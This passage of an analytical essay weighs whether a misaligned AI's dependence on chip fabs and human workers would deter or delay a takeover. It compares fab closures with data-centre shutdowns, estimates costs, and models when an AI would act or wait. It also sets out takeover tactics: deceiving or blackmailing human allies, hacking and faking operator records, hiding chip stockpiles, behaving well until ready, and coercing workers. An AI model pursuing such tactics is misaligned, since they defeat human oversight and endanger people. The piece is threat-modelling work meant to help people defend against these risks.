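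*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and sabotage, deterrence under this plan would rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

MIRI's treaty also allows force in extreme cases, but only against facilities that are developing superintelligence. States would have to exhaust the alternatives first, except in an emergency, and stop using force once the dangerous work had ended. Neither proposal calls for destroying fabs to defeat a misaligned AI.

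### Closing fabs compared with switching off data centres

Closing the fabs would leave all existing chips running, and chips already in production could still be added to them. The pipeline can hold up to 26 weeks of production, the last ten of them after chips leave the fab. A stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year could therefore still grow by up to 58% (2.5^0.5 = 1.58) after the fabs closed.

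The table starts from the earlier example of 40 million H100e. It ignores chip failures, which would remove less than a tenth of the stock in the first year if the annual failure rate is 9% or lower. The data centres are the roughly 100 that Epoch AI tracks, which hold about 46% of the total.

| What people do | Running after one day | Running after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 million | 100 million |
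| Stop starting wafers, but finish those in production | 40 million | 63 million |
| Stop the fabs at once, but package finished wafers | 40 million | 48 million |
| Stop the fabs, packaging and deliveries at once | 40 million | 40 million |
| Switch off the hundred data centres only | 22 million | 82 million |
| Switch off those data centres and stop all production and deliveries | 22 million | 22 million |

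Switching off the data centres has an immediate effect, but new chips would replace the lost computing power in about five months if the fabs kept running and the AI could install what they made. Closing the fabs has almost no effect at first, because chip failures alone would take nearly seven years to remove 46% of the stock at a steady 9% a year, or eight and a half years on the wear-out curve. Switching off data centres would therefore do far more against a takeover already under way. Closing the fabs would help mainly by stopping the AI from replacing the computing power it had lost.

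Data centres can be shut down without damage and are easier to restart than fabs. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify that the chips were off, and that even a forced shutdown would probably cause little collateral damage. But a misaligned AI would presumably defend the data centres it was running in, or copy itself to others beforehand. Fabs might be easier to close, because the AI doesn't run in them.

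Closing the fabs suits an early warning better, because the growth that it prevents hasn't happened yet. Suppose, with an invented threshold, that AI becomes dangerous when its effective computing power (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) reaches 25 times today's level. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the time until the threshold is

t = ln 25 / (ln 2.5 + ln 3) = 1.6 years

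If the stock of chips stopped growing today, better algorithms alone would reach the threshold in 2.9 years. Closing the fabs would delay this by 1.3 years, or by only about 11 months if they finished the wafers in production. If limits on research also cut efficiency growth to 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would be nearly eight years away. This supports MIRI's choice to restrict research as well as chips, although having fewer chips for experiments would itself slow research somewhat.

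Who gains from closing the fabs also depends on who already has the chips. If a misaligned AI holds 4 million of the 40 million H100e, closing the fabs keeps it in a weak position. If it holds 30 million, people are left with 10 million and no way to make more. They would then lose more from the closure than the AI would, and the AI could want the fabs closed.

### What it would cost, and how long rebuilding would take

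Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that losing Taiwan's contract chip factories for a year would cost the world's electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Both dollar figures are probably too low now, since they predate the boom in AI chips.

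Estimates for a war over Taiwan are much higher. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost at about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, head of the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War. These figures include far more than lost chips, so they don't measure the cost of closing the fabs peacefully.

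Even an interruption to the fabs' energy supply might be very expensive. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that such an interruption could devastate the world economy, though Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026).

Losing every advanced fab would be worse than losing only Taiwan's, partly because South Korea makes most of the HBM. Recovery would also take far longer than after an accident like the Naka fire, because no working fab could lend engineers or spare tools. At ASML's 2025 rate of sales, replacing the roughly 300 EUV machines sold since 2018 would take more than six years. The planned increases in capacity would shorten this, but ASML's suppliers need chips too, so a shortage could slow them down.

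A halt limited to AI chips would cost much less than a halt to all chipmaking, because makers of phones, cars and medical equipment would still get their chips. AI companies and their investors would bear most of the loss, along with people who would have used the extra computing power. Nobody has published a good estimate of the total cost.

Rebuilding would also take only three to six years, while a large stock of chips might last roughly 20 years on the wear-out curve. If the AI could persuade or force people to rebuild the industry, new chips would arrive long before the old ones ran out. Destroying the fabs would therefore not defeat the AI unless people also prevented the rebuilding.

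### Objections and replies

False alarms may be far more common than real emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year has a 1% chance of a real threat that people detect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Five out of six alarms would then be false. Based on the 2021 estimate of lost revenue, closing Taiwan's fabs for three months would cost about $120 billion. Destroying them would cost about $1.8 trillion, including three years of lost revenue and rebuilding. A mistaken closure would cost about one-fifteenth as much, and people could end it as soon as they discovered the mistake. This is a strong reason to choose reversible acts when the evidence is uncertain, as it nearly always would be early on, when closing fabs helps most.

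However, if people keep the fabs ready to restart, an AI that captures them can restart them too. Removing critical parts and storing them in several countries would be a compromise, since it would slow a restart without destroying the plants.

An attack on another country's fabs would probably start a war. A government could close its own fabs without that risk, but it might refuse because it would fall behind any country that kept producing. An agreement to stop production would solve this problem only if each side could check that the other had stopped. Fabs are easier to inspect than software because advanced plants are large, few and dependent on machines from one supplier.

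A hidden stockpile of chips would let an AI keep growing for a while after production ended. By the earlier extrapolation, about 9 million H100e may be waiting for installation at any time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about groups of 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An AI might therefore escape detection by dividing the 10,000 H100e used earlier as the minimum stock among a little over a hundred small sites. But it couldn't easily train large models this way, and once production ended, each group that inspectors found would reduce its remaining stock.

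Some plants would probably survive or stay outside any agreement. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States in July 2026, but that Taiwan's government intends to keep the most advanced technology at home. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy minister thinks American capacity is unlikely ever to match the island's. New fabs abroad would reduce the economic damage from losing Taiwan's, but an AI could use them too, so people would have more plants to close.

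China's output shows that even a few fabs left running could matter. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The same estimate puts US output at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. If a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100e, Huawei will make between 160,000 and 320,000 H100e a year. That is tiny for a company trying to compete with OpenAI, but it is at least 16 times the minimum stock. Closing every fab outside China would therefore stop most of an AI's growth without threatening its survival, so a halt that had to deprive an AI of the chips it needs to survive would require China's participation.

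The hardest objection to answer is that a capable AI would see the closure coming. It could order chips early, hide some, and persuade officials that the alarm was false. It could also make the economy so dependent on new chips that no government dared to stop production. People could agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a halt, and rehearse one without AI advice or help. This would work only if the AI hadn't yet gained influence over the governments and companies that would have to act.

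## Whether the dependence would deter a misaligned AI or only delay it

If a misaligned AI leaves people alone because it sees that it needs them to make and repair its hardware, they may never have to close a fab. Whether it would leave them alone depends on its goals, its beliefs about its own hardware, and what it risks by waiting.

### Four objections about motive and skill

Heninger's post for AI Impacts answers four objections that bear on this choice. The first is that an AI might run its whole supply chain without practice, which Heninger calls a gamble. To use invented numbers, if running the supply chain takes 50 separate skills and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that they all work is only about 8%.

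Most first-time failures would delay the AI, though, and it might have plenty of time. Power and cooling have to work from the first day, but on the wear-out curve used earlier, an AI could fail at chip-making for nearly 20 years before its hardware ran out. Heninger's reply is therefore strong if the AI still relies on the public grid, but much weaker if it lacks only the ability to make chips.

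The AI could also practise first, though Heninger expects that people would notice. They might even ask it to prove that it could rebuild itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), which he calls an obviously dangerous request. But companies now ask for much of this practice. If Samsung puts robots to work on its tools in 2028, an AI will learn maintenance there as part of its assigned work, so people could watch all of the practice without seeing it as a warning. A rehearsal of the whole chain, from quartz mine to finished accelerator, would still be very hard to disguise as ordinary business.

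A misaligned AI could also get around its dependence by enslaving or persuading the people who have the skills. Heninger answers that there are too many of them in too many countries, but this assumes that the AI has to win them over. Fab workers already do the work, so the AI may only have to keep them from finding a reason to stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how an AI that still needed human labour could gain power by covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying people to complete tasks, or hacking infrastructure. A reader replying to the LessWrong copy of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects that a greedy AI's cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. The AI's dependence would then keep some people alive without protecting their freedom.

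The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger says that an AI with long-term goals would care, because it must survive to pursue them, and that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power. This covers most cases, but an AI whose goal was to minimise human carbon emissions could achieve it by killing everyone and then breaking down. Heninger accepts that murder-suicide happens among people and could happen with AI, though he finds it less worrying than killing for power.

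### Reasoning from the AI's side

Byrnes, who later argued that an AI could live on scavenged chips, criticised the post in a comment on the AI Impacts site. He agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought how long was an interesting question. But he objected that the post did not try to "think from the AI's perspective", as someone who wanted to solve these problems would, and so missed "obvious partial mitigations". He suggested imagining a human with as much influence as people might realistically give an AI in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people.

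It seems a company's chief financial officer could do quite a lot to keep an AI running longer. The officer could approve a backup site with its own solar panels and batteries, order more spare parts than the engineers asked for, and sign a trial contract with a robot maker. A thousand accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $30 million, which would be a large purchase for the company but not a suspicious one. These steps would increase L, the time the AI could keep running on its existing hardware. They would leave T, the time it needs to set up its own chip supply, about the same, because none of them would enable anyone to make a chip. Byrnes's criticism therefore weakens Heninger's claim that killing everyone would be suicide more than it weakens the claim that AI will need people for a long time.

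In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky assumes AI systems that are no cleverer than people, have no bodies, and coordinate against humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. People could respond by attacking or switching off the few places where most of the servers are, so the AI systems would want what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely.

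He describes several ways to get one. AI systems could use lies, blackmail, money or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy land in their own names. They could also hack the company that runs them and fake its records, so that the servers seemed to be doing the company's work. Or they could make a deal with a government. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. Limiting the number of AI systems might not help, because a single one could copy itself to hacked servers and, with a few allies, pass for a trading firm that rents a lot of computing power.

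Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra, wasn't convinced. In a discussion on his newsletter, Understanding AI, he asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would report it. A factory on a remote island would need a port and an airport first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

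This reply works well for armies and also for secret chip fabs, because fabs are enormous and need machines from a single supplier. It works less well for data centres, because thousands of companies rent servers and nobody asks to meet their chief executives. So Karnofsky's methods could plausibly give an AI many more chips, but all of them would have come from fabs that people run.

### What would have to be true for deterrence to work

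*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* distinguishes three requirements for an AI to seek a takeover: the ability to plan and act, goals that a takeover would serve, and incentives that favour it overall. Needing human-made chips affects only the incentives, and this need would outweigh the incentives for a takeover only under certain conditions.

The dependence would deter a misaligned AI only if its goals extend into the distant future. An AI that can achieve its goals within a year loses nothing when its chips fail in year ten.

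To be deterred, an AI also has to understand how much it depends on people. Another reader of Heninger's post imagines an AI that seizes computing power, communications and electricity without thinking ahead. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to do it. The reader compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war, and suspects that an AI able to cause this much harm may appear sooner than one clever enough to avoid harming itself. Even if such mistakes are rare, many AI systems would have the chance to make one. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.1% chance of misjudging their position and acting on it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

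Rivals can make waiting too dangerous for a misaligned AI, however badly it needs human-made chips. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an AI that expects a new version to replace it may act without being sure of success. Another company's AI, with different goals, could also take control first.

Finally, the dependence would deter the AI only if it found a long period of weakness unacceptable. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might spend years or decades gathering resources and influence, because it could be effectively immortal. An AI that patient should also be willing to spend decades recovering after a takeover. If nobody were left to exploit its weakness, it might accept losing most of its chips for 20 years in order to control everything afterwards.

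### Acting now compared with waiting

Suppose that an AI could take control today, with a probability p that its hardware would then collapse before it learned to make more. It could instead wait n years until it no longer needed people, with a probability q each year that they would discover and correct it. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If it waits, it succeeds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Acting now is the better choice when

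1 − p > (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows how high the yearly risk of discovery has to be before acting now is better.

| Risk of hardware collapse if it acts now (p) | 2-year wait | 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 29% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 90% | 68% | 37% | 21% | 11% |

An AI that is 90% likely to lose its hardware if it acts now has good reason to wait ten years, unless its risk of discovery is above 21% a year. If its chips are durable enough to lower the risk of losing its hardware to 10%, a yearly discovery risk of about 1% is enough to make it act now. Rivals also give it a reason to act early. With a 5% yearly risk of discovery, the AI should act now rather than wait ten years only if its risk of losing its hardware is below 40%. If there is also a 15% yearly chance that another AI takes control first, that threshold rises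 to 88%.

A misaligned AI could act at some point between now and full independence. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an online post, suggests that it would compromise, weighing its improving odds against the rate at which further training changes its goals. Suppose that its chance of keeping its hardware after a takeover is 10% now and rises by nine percentage points a year. If the yearly risk of discovery or retraining is 5%, it does best to wait ten years, until that chance reaches 100%. If the risk is 20%, it does best to act after three years, when it would still have a 63% chance of losing its hardware.

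Close supervision would therefore tend to make attempts happen sooner. These attempts should be easier to defeat, because the AI would be weaker and still dependent on people. But an attempt that eventually destroyed the AI's own hardware could still kill a great many people first.

Several readers doubted that an early AI would calculate like this. They expected some systems to attempt a takeover too soon and others to wait too long. One reader pointed out that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined has safer options, such as trading with people, seeking legal rights, or arguing openly for what it wants. An AI that needs human-made chips has more reason to choose these options, because they all keep the fabs running.

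Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, builds a model that also includes how much the AI values the future. The AI earns one unit of reward each year that it runs. It values each year d times as much as the year before, and people shut it down with probability q each year. If it never confronts them, its expected reward is 1/(1 − d(1 − q)). If it does, it pays a cost C once and then collects d/(1 − d), because nobody can shut it down any more. Confrontation pays if

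C < d/(1 − d) − 1/(1 − d(1 − q))

With d = 0.99 and a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up as much as 48 years' reward to be free of the risk. With d = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up less than four years' reward. With d = 0.5, it never confronts people, even if the yearly risk is 50%.

Saklakov's model assumes that the AI always wins and then runs forever, so it leaves out hardware wear. Including wear changes the result considerably. If the chips last L years after the takeover and are never replaced, the AI's total payoff from confrontation is only d(1 − dᴸ)/(1 − d). With d = 0.99, C = 0 and a 1% yearly risk of shutdown, the chips would have to last about 70 years before confrontation became the better choice. With a 10% risk, ten years would be enough. If the chips last 20 years, as they might on the wear-out curve, confrontation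 is the better choice once the yearly risk of shutdown is above about 4.6%.

So even an AI that was certain to lose its hardware in the end might attack if it expected people to shut it down sooner. This calculation overstates the value of attacking because it counts the AI's last years, when few chips still work, as highly as the first. But it also leaves out the chance that the AI learns to make chips in time, which would make an attack more attractive.

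### Could the two sides make a deal?

If an AI needs fabs and people want what the AI produces, both lose by fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. In the model, each side compares the share of the world's resources it would get in peace with its chance of winning everything, minus what it would lose in the war.

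Suppose that the resources are worth 100, the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the AI and 30 to people, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 to war. If war also cut off the AI's chip supply, raising its loss to 40, war would be worth only 20 to it, and both sides would prefer any deal that gave it between 20 and 70. Dependence on chips widens the range of possible deals and helps people get a better one.

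Goldstein doubts that such deals would hold. The two sides may disagree about their chances because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the balance of power would keep shifting towards the AI. In the example, once robots had reduced the AI's losses from war back to 10, it would no longer settle for less than 50, and it cannot commit in advance to accepting less. People who foresee this have a reason to act early, and the AI then has a reason to act before they do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns about this security dilemma.

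Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models when people would lose their leverage over an AI. The two sides divide a fixed amount of resources, and the AI is fully productive only if people get enough to keep working and maintain the infrastructure. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ (theta), which measures its independence. Suppose people need 20% of the resources to keep working and 30% to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about them, a division that leaves both sides better off exists only while θ is below 70%. An AI that would lose 40% of its output without people might still offer them good terms, but one that would lose 20% would do better to take everything.

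People's bargaining position could therefore collapse while the AI still used their fabs. Mohseni adds that people also have leverage if they can impose costs on the AI, for example by destroying its equipment. But the same damage matters less to an AI that produces more, so this leverage shrinks too. Once both kinds of leverage are gone, people do well only if the AI cares about them.

### How many people the AI needs

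Forecasts of self-sufficient AI predict when an AI will need no people. Cotra would rather judge the risk of a takeover by tracking how many people an AI still needs. In her debate with Lee, she said it really matters whether that number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She guesses that it is tens of millions today.

Lee didn't know whether the number of people needed was in the millions or hundreds of millions, but he doubted that it could fall to thousands, even with millions of robots doing most of the work. People climb telephone poles to replace cables, fell trees, and crawl through narrow spaces to connect fibres. These jobs are so widely scattered that the people who do them couldn't all live in one place.

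As the number of workers an AI depends on falls, coercing them or paying them to defect becomes much easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can spend $10 billion a year on rewards. That is only $250 each for 40 million people, which wouldn't buy much loyalty, but $10 million each for 1,000. The AI could also guard 1,000 people in one place, if their work could be done there.

Some people might help without payment. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly serve a misaligned AI, about 800,000 people worldwide would do so. That is far too few to replace tens of millions of workers but far more than 1,000. Most wouldn't have the right skills, since at this rate a fab with 3,000 employees would probably employ none of them. This is why Cotra also asks how much expertise the people need. If an AI could direct untrained volunteers through earpieces, as she suggests, it could choose from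 all 800,000.

Such a group would be difficult to keep secret. If each person who knows what they are working for has a 1% chance per year of telling someone, a group of ten has a 90% chance of staying secret for a year. For a group of 100 the chance is 37%, and for 1,000 it is practically zero. Until an AI is safe from shutdown, it would therefore do better to rely on large numbers of people who believe they are working for an ordinary customer.

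The number of people an AI needs also depends on how long it has to last. By the estimate given earlier, 2,000 to 4,000 people could do the unplanned repairs for 40 million H100e, or a few times that many on more realistic assumptions. The figure of tens of millions is a guess at the workforce of the whole economy behind today's AI, including power stations, mines and the production of new chips. An AI could therefore need few enough people for the next year that it could coerce them, but still need millions for the next 30 years. A useful estimate would give separate numbers for keeping existing chips running, replacing those that fail, and adding more.

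Nobody has made such an estimate. Cotra's other approach, also in Planned Obsolescence, asks how much AI production would fall without people. She describes three stages. The first is adequacy, when AI could produce something on its own. The second is parity, when removing the AI systems would slow production more than removing the people. The third is supremacy, when removing the people would speed production up. She warns that people will struggle to tell when AI reaches adequacy, because nobody will bother to hand the work over to systems that can barely do it. The AI might not know either, so it could be deterred after it had stopped needing people, or attack while it still needed them.

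### What a delay would be worth

Noosphere89, who argued with Byrnes about scavenging, thinks the hard part of an AI takeover is automating enough of the economy that people are no longer needed, and that killing people is easy by comparison. Noosphere89 also thinks that until then, an escaped AI would have little hardware to work with, so methods of controlling AI inside the leading companies would protect people better than if any escaped copy could thrive.

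Byrnes pointed out that Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with only human intelligence and charm, and asked why an AI couldn't do the same. Noosphere89 replied that Stalin waited a long time, used an office he already held, and made and broke alliances. Other people handled the logistics, and he didn't have to build an economy from nothing. Noosphere89 expects a successful AI takeover to go much the same way.

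That answer supports a delay before extinction, but hardly one before people lose control. Stalin needed millions of workers throughout his rule, and this gave them very little power over him. Cotra thinks AI could likewise control the world while it still needs people. She adds in Planned Obsolescence that it could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret. People could then permanently lose control years before the first fab ran without human staff.

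The value of a delay before a misaligned AI secures control depends on how likely people are to discover and correct it in that time. If they have a 5% chance of doing so each year, a ten-year delay gives them a 40% chance overall. A 20% yearly chance gives them 89%, provided that the AI doesn't act early, and a 0.5% yearly chance gives them only 5%. After the AI has secured control, its continued need for fab workers helps people very little unless those workers can still organise and refuse to work.

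People could try to make the dependence last longer. A reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another reader suggested allowing such robots only under the control of on-site operators, with perhaps ten robots per operator. The first reader replied that inspectors can judge a robot's dexterity more easily than they can tell whether it has a wireless connection. That reader added that any such rule has to work worldwide because breaking it would be very profitable, and admitted that the ban would be expensive. Chipmakers would strongly resist it, since they want these robots for their fabs.
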